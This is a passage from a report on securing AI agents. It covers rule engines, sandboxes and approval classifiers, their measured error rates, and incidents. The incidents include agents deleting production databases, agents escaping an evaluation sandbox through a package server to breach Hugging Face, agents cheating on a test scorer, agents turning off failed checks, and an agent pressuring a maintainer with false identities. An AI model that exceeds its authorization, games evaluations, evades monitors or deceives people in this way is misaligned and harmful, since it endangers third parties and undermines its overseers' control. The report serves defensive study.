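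Several design choices also favoured Progent or limited the scope of the tests. On AgentDojo, a generic policy let every agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools, so the drafted rules mostly governed actions that change or send something. Shi and colleagues removed two travel tasks in which the attacker steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because any policy that lets the agent book a hotel would also allow that booking. The agent models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist injection better without help. That would leave Progent fewer attacks to stop, though it still blocked about nine-tenths of the attacks that got past Claude Sonnet 4.

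### Strands Box's four exits and shared history

Progent can check only the calls that pass through it. In the version that needs no changes to an agent's code, Progent runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, and tools built into the harness bypass it. Strands Box addresses this by putting the policy engine behind a sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, AWS released it as a developer preview for Macs with Apple's own processors and plans a Linux version. It uses Seatbelt, as Claude Code and Codex do on macOS, and leaves the agent four exits:

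- a shell interpreter, which runs its commands
- a Python interpreter, which runs code it has written
- a broker, which passes its requests to MCP servers
- a gateway, which carries its network traffic

At each exit, a program called the Dogwood Local Engine checks the action against the same set of rules and refuses it unless a rule permits it. Brooker, the AWS engineer who helped design Firecracker, writes that the sandbox guarantees that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box". Microsoft had to close a gap that let Azure SRE Agent use another channel to perform an action blocked in one tool. Using a single engine for every exit addresses that problem, as long as the rules describe the action in terms that apply to all four exits.

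The four checkpoints also record events in one shared history. Suppose a company forbids web requests after an agent has read from the customer-data directory. The agent runs a Python script that reads a customer file, and the Python interpreter records the read. Later, a shell command tries to upload a report. The network gateway checks the request with the engine, which finds the earlier read in the history and blocks the upload. Without that read, the engine could have allowed the same request.

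A refusal can also help the agent plan. In AWS's example, an agent that handles service failures is allowed to post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. A fourth post in that time fails with an error that names the rule, so the model can respond by waiting.

Like Azure SRE Agent, Strands Box has a credential proxy. The agent holds a placeholder for each key the developer has configured, and the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves. The gateway signs requests to AWS's own services.

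The main gap is direct file access, which a developer can grant the agent by listing files in a settings file, `box.toml`. The operating system then enforces the boundary, but the policy engine doesn't check reads and writes inside it, and the history doesn't record them. If the customer-data directory is on the list, the agent can read it without creating an event, so the rule against later uploads never takes effect. For a rule to cover a file, the developer has to leave the file off the list so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

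Help Net Security reports no tests of how many attacks Strands Box stops or how often it interrupts legitimate work. Progent has benchmark results, but the argument for Strands Box is based on its design.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Dogwood, the language for Strands Box's rules, extends an older AWS language called Cedar. AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 and also uses it in AgentCore, its hosted service for running agents. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar evaluates each request separately, so nothing that happened earlier affects its answer. Progent's rules work the same way. But a company may want an agent to get approval first, stay under a running total, or stop contacting outsiders once it has read confidential data. Enforcing any of these rules requires knowing what happened before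 the request.

A Dogwood rule can contain a temporal condition, which refers to earlier tool calls and their results within a set period. It can check whether an event happened, count events, count distinct values or add up amounts. The interpreter evaluates the condition using the event history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact about the current request. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

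AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. Both details must match, because approval to sell ten shares in one company should not cover selling a thousand in another.

Brooker suggests a similar rule for coding agents, which would let an agent run `git push` only after the tests pass. This would suit the failing-test agent, but if the rule checked only that the tests had passed at some point, the agent could edit the code afterwards and push the untested edit. A better rule would also require that the code hasn't been edited since the tests passed. In Strands Box, this would work only if edits went through the interpreters, because edits to a project folder on the direct-access list produce no events. Neither version would detect an agent that passed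 the tests by deleting the one that failed.

A rule that looks correct can fail when an agent sends several requests at once. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and sends three simultaneous requests for $2,000 each. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each request, so it allows all three and the agent transfers $6,000. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the engine refuses the third because it takes the total past the limit. Agents often make several tool calls at the same time, so whoever writes a rule cannot assume that one action finishes before the next begins.

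In AgentCore, the history covers only one session, and the program that calls the service chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a limit of ten calls per session starts again with every new session. The agent should therefore not control that identifier. A condition can look back at most 24 hours, so AgentCore cannot enforce a weekly spending limit this way.

History-dependent rules also lose some of Cedar's strengths. The engine has to store events, and a check may take longer as the record grows. The record needs protection because false events or wrong timestamps would produce wrong decisions, and because tool-call histories can contain sensitive data. The largest loss is that Cedar's automated analysis tools, which can prove facts about a set of rules, do not work on temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Progent's solver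 would have a similar problem, because it compares fixed sets of allowed calls, and under a history-dependent rule the allowed set changes with every action.

### Following the data with Prompt Flow Integrity and CaMeL

Neither system can easily stop data injection, such as a bug report that gives the wrong name for a missing package. A Progent rule can allow the agent to install a package with that name, but it doesn't record that the name came from a stranger. Dogwood's history would show that the agent read the bug report, but not whether the name in the later tool call came from the report. A rule could block all installations after the agent reads a report, but that would also block the legitimate fix.

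Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks such origins. It divides the agent into a trusted agent, which handles trusted data and can use powerful tools, and an untrusted agent, which has few rights and reads text from outsiders. The trusted agent receives an identifier in place of that text. It can pass the identifier to another step or have PFI compute something from the data behind it, but it never reads the text itself, so an instruction hidden there cannot change its plan. PFI also checks for untrusted data that is about to enter a powerful tool call. Before the failing-test agent installs the package, this check could detect that the package name came from the bug report.

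Kim and colleagues measured a secure utility rate, the share of tasks an agent completes while also resisting attack. Across several models, the rate on AgentDojo was 27.84% with ReAct, a standard agent design, and 55.67% with PFI. On AgentBench OS, which tests work in an operating system, it rose from 2.63% with ReAct to 67.79% with PFI. No attacks succeeded against PFI on either benchmark.

These numbers combine safety and usefulness, so they don't measure how much PFI reduces usefulness. Since no attacks succeeded, the missing 44% on AgentDojo is presumably tasks the agent failed to complete, and an agent without PFI may have failed many of them too. PFI's figures also aren't comparable with Progent's, because the two research groups used different models and measures.

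CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan earlier. According to Shi and colleagues, it works out the order of steps and the movement of data from the user's trusted request, so untrusted text cannot change what the program does next. This approach suits a request such as "email Alice the minutes of Monday's meeting", whose steps are clear from the start. The approach is harder to apply to "fix the failing test", because the right steps depend on the bug report and the error messages. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL reduces usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent needs only a check in front of the tools.

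Strands Box's rule about customer data lies between the two approaches. Once the agent has read a confidential file, the rule treats every later upload as suspect, even if it contains nothing from the file. This blocks some legitimate uploads, but it avoids having to work out which words influenced the model, which Kim and colleagues consider a hard problem.

### Writing rules that are correct

AWS accepts that policies help only if they are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Progent's two rules for the failing test meet that standard, because a developer can read them in a few seconds and notice a wrong branch name. The share-sale rule is harder to read, and the error in the $5,000 limit is hard to spot even in a short rule.

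Brooker concedes that Dogwood policies can look difficult to read and write, but says that leading coding agents already write them well, and that AWS supplies instructions to help them. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a separate tool that converts a company's written policies into Dogwood. These tools make the first draft easier to produce, but somebody still has to confirm that it matches what the company meant, and the people who most need the tool may have the most trouble reading its output.

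AgentCore can run a rule in log-only mode, which records the actions the rule would have refused but lets them proceed. An administrator could use the log to find rules that block ordinary work, but would be less likely to find rules that permit too much, because ordinary work seldom includes an attack or three simultaneous transfers. Administrators have to test those cases deliberately.

People can write a few stable prohibitions and let a model draft the narrow rules for each task, a practical division that Progent's generic policies support. The prohibitions still apply if the drafted rules are too loose. If the rules are too strict, the agent asks for an expansion or fails. The company has to review only the prohibitions, which rarely change.

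### Misleading the model that drafts the policy

A language model that drafts policies may itself be vulnerable to the injections those policies are meant to stop. Shi and colleagues tested this with three attacks designed to get the drafting model to allow the attacker's tools, again with every expansion approved. The attacks succeeded only marginally more often than ordinary injections. A better attack might succeed more often, but if the owner refuses expansions, the solver ensures that even a completely fooled drafting model can only remove permissions.

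The protection is weaker when a person approves expansions, because an attacker can make the request look reasonable. The failing-test agent should install missing packages, so a developer would probably approve a rule allowing the wrong package name from the bug report. The solver can establish that the update adds a permission, but not whether the task needs it.

Progent also assumes that the user's own request is harmless. A model drafting rules from the deceived employee's prompt in Anthropic's February exercise might well have allowed the step that sent out the credentials, since the user appeared to ask for it. Only a generic rule, such as one forbidding any tool from reading the credentials folder, would have stopped that step regardless of which rules the model drafted.

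### Work that fixed tools do not describe

The tools in AgentDojo have clear arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, but coding agents do much of their work through one tool that accepts any shell command as text. A Progent rule could allow `npm test` by matching those words, but the command runs whatever code the project contains, which the rule does not check. Such rules work best if the harness offers narrow tools such as `push`, with the repository and branch as separate arguments. Developers would have to build those tools, and an agent limited to them could not improvise when a task needs something else.

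Strands Box supplies its own shell and Python interpreters, so its rules can cover steps inside a script. Once the shell starts a program such as npm, that program runs on its own, and presumably only the network gateway and the operating system's boundary limit what it can do.

AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which goes further by running scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the system. Every operation, such as reading a log or restarting a service, goes through a function that Rex provides, and Rex checks the operation against a Cedar policy. Rex would suit an agent that writes short scripts to maintain servers. It would not help much with the failing test, because the project's test suite is already written in JavaScript.

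Progent cannot yet govern agents that click and type on a screen, because a click's arguments give its position but not what the button does. Shi and colleagues suggest that future policies could limit clicks to one application's part of the screen. Such a policy would keep Claude Cowork inside a spreadsheet, for example, but could not distinguish saving a row from deleting it.

### More code to trust

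Strands Box protects an agent's user only if two interpreters, a broker and a gateway all work correctly, in addition to the rule checker and the operating system. Brooker acknowledges that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of unusual inputs.

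Those measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. After the Cowork disclosure, Anthropic advised being wary of custom security components, and Strands Box contains several new ones. Seatbelt has been used on Macs for years, but it cannot correct a gateway that misreads a request and forwards it. Progent adds fewer components, mainly a rule checker and an established solver called Z3, but it doesn't confine programs once a tool has started them.

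The extra code is easiest to justify when an agent could do harm by misusing access it needs. A plain sandbox with no network access protects customer data well if the agent never needs to send anything. An agent that reads customer records and emails colleagues needs both permissions, and a sandbox cannot make one depend on the other. In that case, a policy engine with bugs may still be safer than none, if a failure leaves the sandbox's file and network limits in place.

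## Claude Code's auto mode and approval by people or models

Written rules work best for actions that can be described in advance, which is hard to do for much of a coding agent's work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed its user's approval for every file write, shell command and network request. The developer with the failing test would have had to approve running the tests, editing the code, installing the package and pushing the fix, some of them several times. Within weeks Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, where people paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts added up. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that answers the prompts in the user's place.

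### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97% without explaining the difference.

Neither number proves that users were inattentive. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will approve 97 of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, also approves about 99% of the requests it receives. How many dangerous requests people approve matters more, and it can't be calculated from the approval rate alone.

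For an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The 13.6% is a weaker guide to ordinary work, because the testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs. A developer with credentials for a live system might read the prompts more carefully.

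Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though some of those rejections are presumably about design rather than safety. Many users avoid the individual permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules cover every Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found this kind of broad rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

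Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to have shifted their attention from single steps to the overall direction of the task. This can work for edits, which a developer can undo, but it is too late to interrupt an agent after it has deleted a database.

### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode hands approvals to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether each action may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans.

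Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the harness handles a tool call:

1. If the tool cannot change anything, as with reading or searching files, the call runs. It also runs if one of the user's own rules allows it, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the developer can inspect them through version control.
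3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning through it before it decides. The second answer is final.

For the agent fixing the failing test, reading the code is approved at step 1 and editing it is approved at step 2. Running the tests, installing the package and pushing the fix all go to the classifier.

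The classifier's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, turning off logging and pushing directly to a main branch. It also lists exceptions, including pushes to the session's working branch, so the developer's fix should go through. Another exception covers packages that the project already declares, but not a package named only in a stranger's bug report. Organizations can edit both lists and name the services they trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the current repository.

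The prompt also tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent had the capability and the permission to delete those branches, but the classifier has to estimate whether the deletion was within its authorized autonomy. The classifier's answer depends on what the user said earlier, unlike the result of a Progent rule.

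The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool output, so an instruction hidden in a bug report does not reach the classifier. When Anthropic tried leaving both in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. When Anthropic tried removing the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

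The drawback is that the classifier cannot identify where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

Injected text can still reach the agent, so Anthropic runs a separate check on tool output and adds a warning when something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. Delegation creates another problem. A subagent receives its instructions where the user's message would normally be, which makes every task look authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the agent delegates it, and the subagent's actions before the results go back.

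### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it shuts down.

In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

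Anthropic has since added hard denials for actions such as sending secrets or private code to an outside address. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These denials might have stopped the upload in the February exercise, which the deceived employee requested in their own prompt. But a model still has to recognize the upload as forbidden, so the rule is less dependable than an egress limit.

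### Error rates for 10,000 actions

Anthropic measured auto mode on three sets of actions before making it the default:

- On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of benign actions.
- On 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%, which is the source of the claim that it catches about 83%. Anthropic collected these from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.
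- On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. If those cases were a random sample, a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is not random, because it could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) does not authorize overwriting the branch's history.

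What these rates mean in practice depends on how often agents are overeager, which Anthropic does not report. Let s be the share of overeager actions among N actions. Auto mode then lets 0.17 × s × N overeager actions pass and stops 0.004 × (1 − s) × N benign ones. The share of its refusals that are correct is

0.83s / (0.83s + 0.004(1 − s)).

The table works this out for N = 10,000. Both values of s are illustrative.

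| | s = 1% (illustrative) | s = 0.1% (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 100 | 10 |
| Overeager actions stopped | 83 | About 8 |
| Overeager actions that pass | 17 | About 2 |
| Benign actions stopped | About 40 | About 40 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | About 68% | About 17% |

The classifier stops about the same number of benign actions in both cases, because nearly all actions are benign in each. If overeager actions are rare, about five in six refusals are therefore mistakes. That is tolerable when the agent needs only one more attempt after a mistaken refusal, but it makes counts of refusals hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but many of those refusals could be false alarms.

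The classifier's second stage keeps false alarms low. With s at 1%, the first stage alone would stop about 93 overeager actions and 842 benign ones, so only about one refusal in ten would be correct. The second stage reduces the number of benign actions stopped to 40 but lets about ten more overeager actions through.

Whether 17 misses in 100 is acceptable depends on what the developer would do without auto mode. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise skip every check, but Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each command carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

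In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so asking them to check whatever auto mode allowed would have added very little.

Anthropic's data from real use also suggests that auto mode is safer than manual approval, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advised keeping manual approval for the riskiest work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

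Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never received, so the improvement did not come only from patching known examples.

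### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to cross the sandbox boundary. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. Auto mode does not depend on a sandbox, so its classifier must also check ordinary shell commands.

The reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot. Codex found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

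This arrangement suits persistent agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, which keep running when no user is present. OpenAI combines auto-review with sandboxing, separate agent identities and monitoring for its own persistent agents.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more context than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. This lets it check where a job number came from, but it can also expose the reviewer to text written by an outsider. OpenAI's testers found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

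Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of the exact action. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can refuse again if the organization's policy forbids the action.

Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories. OpenAI used artificial cases for both figures, so the 90.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which came from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act entirely within the sandbox.

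Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's auto-review, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. This shows little about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models even with permission checks turned off. Without auto-review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that setting also removed the Codex sandbox, so auto-review may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI has since changed auto-review, so the results may no longer apply.

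### Approving a plan in advance

NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. It compares "consent fatigue" to a known login attack in which a thief who has someone's password sends them repeated confirmation requests until they tap "approve". An agent that asks too often can produce the same reflex without an attacker. The log then shows that a person approved an action they never considered, which weakens the accountability that approval was supposed to provide.

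NIST mentions that AI companies are developing one alternative, approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions. It says only that these can keep sensitive information out of prompts and reduce consent fatigue. The Japanese technology site @IT gives more detail, describing a defined range of approved actions and a mechanism that stops the agent if it leaves that range.

People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of prompts, which gives some support to the idea, since they appear to think harder about one plan than about a long series of commands. For the failing test, the developer could approve a plan to read one issue, edit the project, install declared packages and push to one branch.

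An approved plan limits the agent only if something outside the model enforces it, for instance by turning it into Progent-style rules. The plan also has to change when the job does. If every unexpected library or error message requires a new approval, the user is back to answering frequent prompts, but a plan loose enough to avoid this permits more than the task needs.

### How often agents choose stronger tools than they need

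These checks would be needed less if agents chose the least powerful suitable tool themselves. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in 544 simulated scenarios, in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with narrow access and three with broader access, any one of which could complete the task. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar, while another could also open the user's emails and files.

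The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to access rights, such as a failed connection. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or finish. Choosing a tool counts as over-privileged if another suitable tool, which the agent has not yet ruled out, has a lower privilege level.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents were most likely to take administrator-level access or bypass a safety check, and least likely to extend an action to more users or systems than the task involved.

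GPT-5.2 chose broader tools much more often after errors. It started with one in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Some of these switches are understandable, since an agent cannot be sure that a connection error is temporary, and a person might also try something else after two failures. But the third narrow tool was still available, and an agent that stopped to ask would not have used extra access.

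Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **General safety training** did not reliably help. A method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
- **Instructions** to prefer narrow tools, and to retry at the same level before moving up, reduced over-privileged choices. The effect weakened once the narrow tools began to fail.
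- **Training on the specific behaviour** worked best. The model first learned from examples of good choices, then practised in simulation with rewards for finishing with narrow tools and penalties for moving up too early. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.02% and barely changed its scores on general tests.

Yang and colleagues built the training scenarios on the same design as the test, so the gain may be smaller with real tools and longer tasks. Even on this test, the trained model took unnecessary access in more than a quarter of scenarios. The best models did far better without the training, but at a rate of a few percent, an organization that runs thousands of tasks would still see many over-privileged choices.

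Another reason not to depend on a model's restraint is that it weakened when something went wrong. Several cases in Anthropic's log began with an error or a failed check. One agent hit a login error and started searching for other credentials. Another failed a check before a software release and tried again with the check turned off. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent improvised a login after its token expired.

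A second model may not catch such choices either. The agent in the study was allowed to use the broader tools, so a reviewer looking for dangerous or unauthorized actions could reasonably approve a calendar query that also opens the whole mailbox. Withholding the broader tool is more dependable. If the failing-test agent has a credential for only one branch and its push fails, it can retry or ask the developer, but it has no stronger credential to try.

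## Incidents in which agents exceeded their authorization

Several agents in 2025 and 2026 had more access than their tasks needed and used it. Others gained access that nobody had given them. The simplest cases involved no escape, because the agent's existing access was enough to cause the damage.

### Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent could still run commands on the production database, which holds the application's live data, and it deleted the records. Lemkin later recovered them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan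 but not act.

The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. Lemkin had restricted what the agent was authorized to do without changing its permissions. Separating the databases does change the permissions, so an agent that ignores a freeze during development should damage only test data.

PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses, suffered a worse loss in May 2026, when an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* PocketOS's chief executive said the guardrails did not stop the agent because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. Backups protect against such a mistake only if the agent's credential cannot delete them too. Azure SRE Agent's policy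 of blocking deletions would probably have prevented both losses.

IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that led to data exposure, disruption or financial loss. That figure covers many kinds of failure, so it does not measure how common excess access is.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious known case began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must find a flaw in software and use it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had a container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages, but no direct internet connection. Packages came from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet. Many research jobs shared one credential for this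 server. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI assumed that network controls would keep the agents off the internet and that separate containers would keep agents with different tasks from communicating. Both boundaries depended on the package server, which many agents could reach, and both failed there.

On 8 July, agents gained access to the public internet. By 13 July, they had compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its live service, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research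 systems and had administrator control of a cluster there by 19 July.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

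No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face; they inferred that it might hold material about their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be working out how the test's scorer operated, more than stealing the answers.

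OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already obtained their flag by cheating. Some had read the test's public code, which also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's internal version of the scorer did not include that check, and the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores.

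Some tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the discussion. Training had encouraged agents to persist, because earlier agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing their environment for a way around a missing tool. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

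At least some of the agents recognized the limit of their authorization in their written reasoning. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal. Another hesitated over the same doubt, and a third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### Warning signs before July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own timeline includes these:

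- **26 May:** Agents used the package server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the server. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator rights on the server. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the weaknesses it knew about.
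- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. They treated the problem as a server compromise and repaired the server, but it still connected highly capable hacking agents to the internet.

OpenAI removed that connection only after a new alert on 19 July. The next day it blocked ExploitGym, moved all jobs in that research environment into microVMs and at first denied them any outbound network access. It later removed the package server from the environment. OpenAI's new design puts two independent layers of network control around high-risk jobs, so a failure in one should not open a route out.

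OpenAI has also expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. Both claims concern an incident OpenAI had already studied closely, and a flag helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

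### Anthropic's tests on real companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' live systems, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string.

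Anthropic assumed that the exercises were cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The instructions told the models that they were offline, as Parnes (2026) notes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A model that believed this would assume that any system it could reach was part of the exercise. Better training against attacking outside systems might not have helped, because the instructions gave the model reason to think it could not reach any. This does not excuse what OpenAI's agents did after they identified Hugging Face as an external service in their own reasoning.

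Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Anthropic therefore learned of some of these breaches months after they happened. It found them only because another company's incident prompted it to look.

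In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarizes an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, says that one laboratory has disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The laboratory is presumably Anthropic, though the higher number could be a count of test runs rather than organizations, which the earlier number counted. Even at this rate, a laboratory that runs so many tests can expect some breaches.

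### The UK's 122 test runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and some of the model providers' safeguards turned off. The network was not misconfigured, and the agents did not break through a boundary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorized actions affecting real online projects or people, in 10 of the 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

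The intended scope of the task was the only limit on the agents' contact with outsiders, and the network did not enforce it. The last check was a volunteer who had not agreed to take part in the test. By October, AISI had described further layers of network isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs.

Agents took unauthorized actions in about 8% of runs. AISI had deliberately created conditions that would reveal the most the agents could do, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

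### When laboratories paused training

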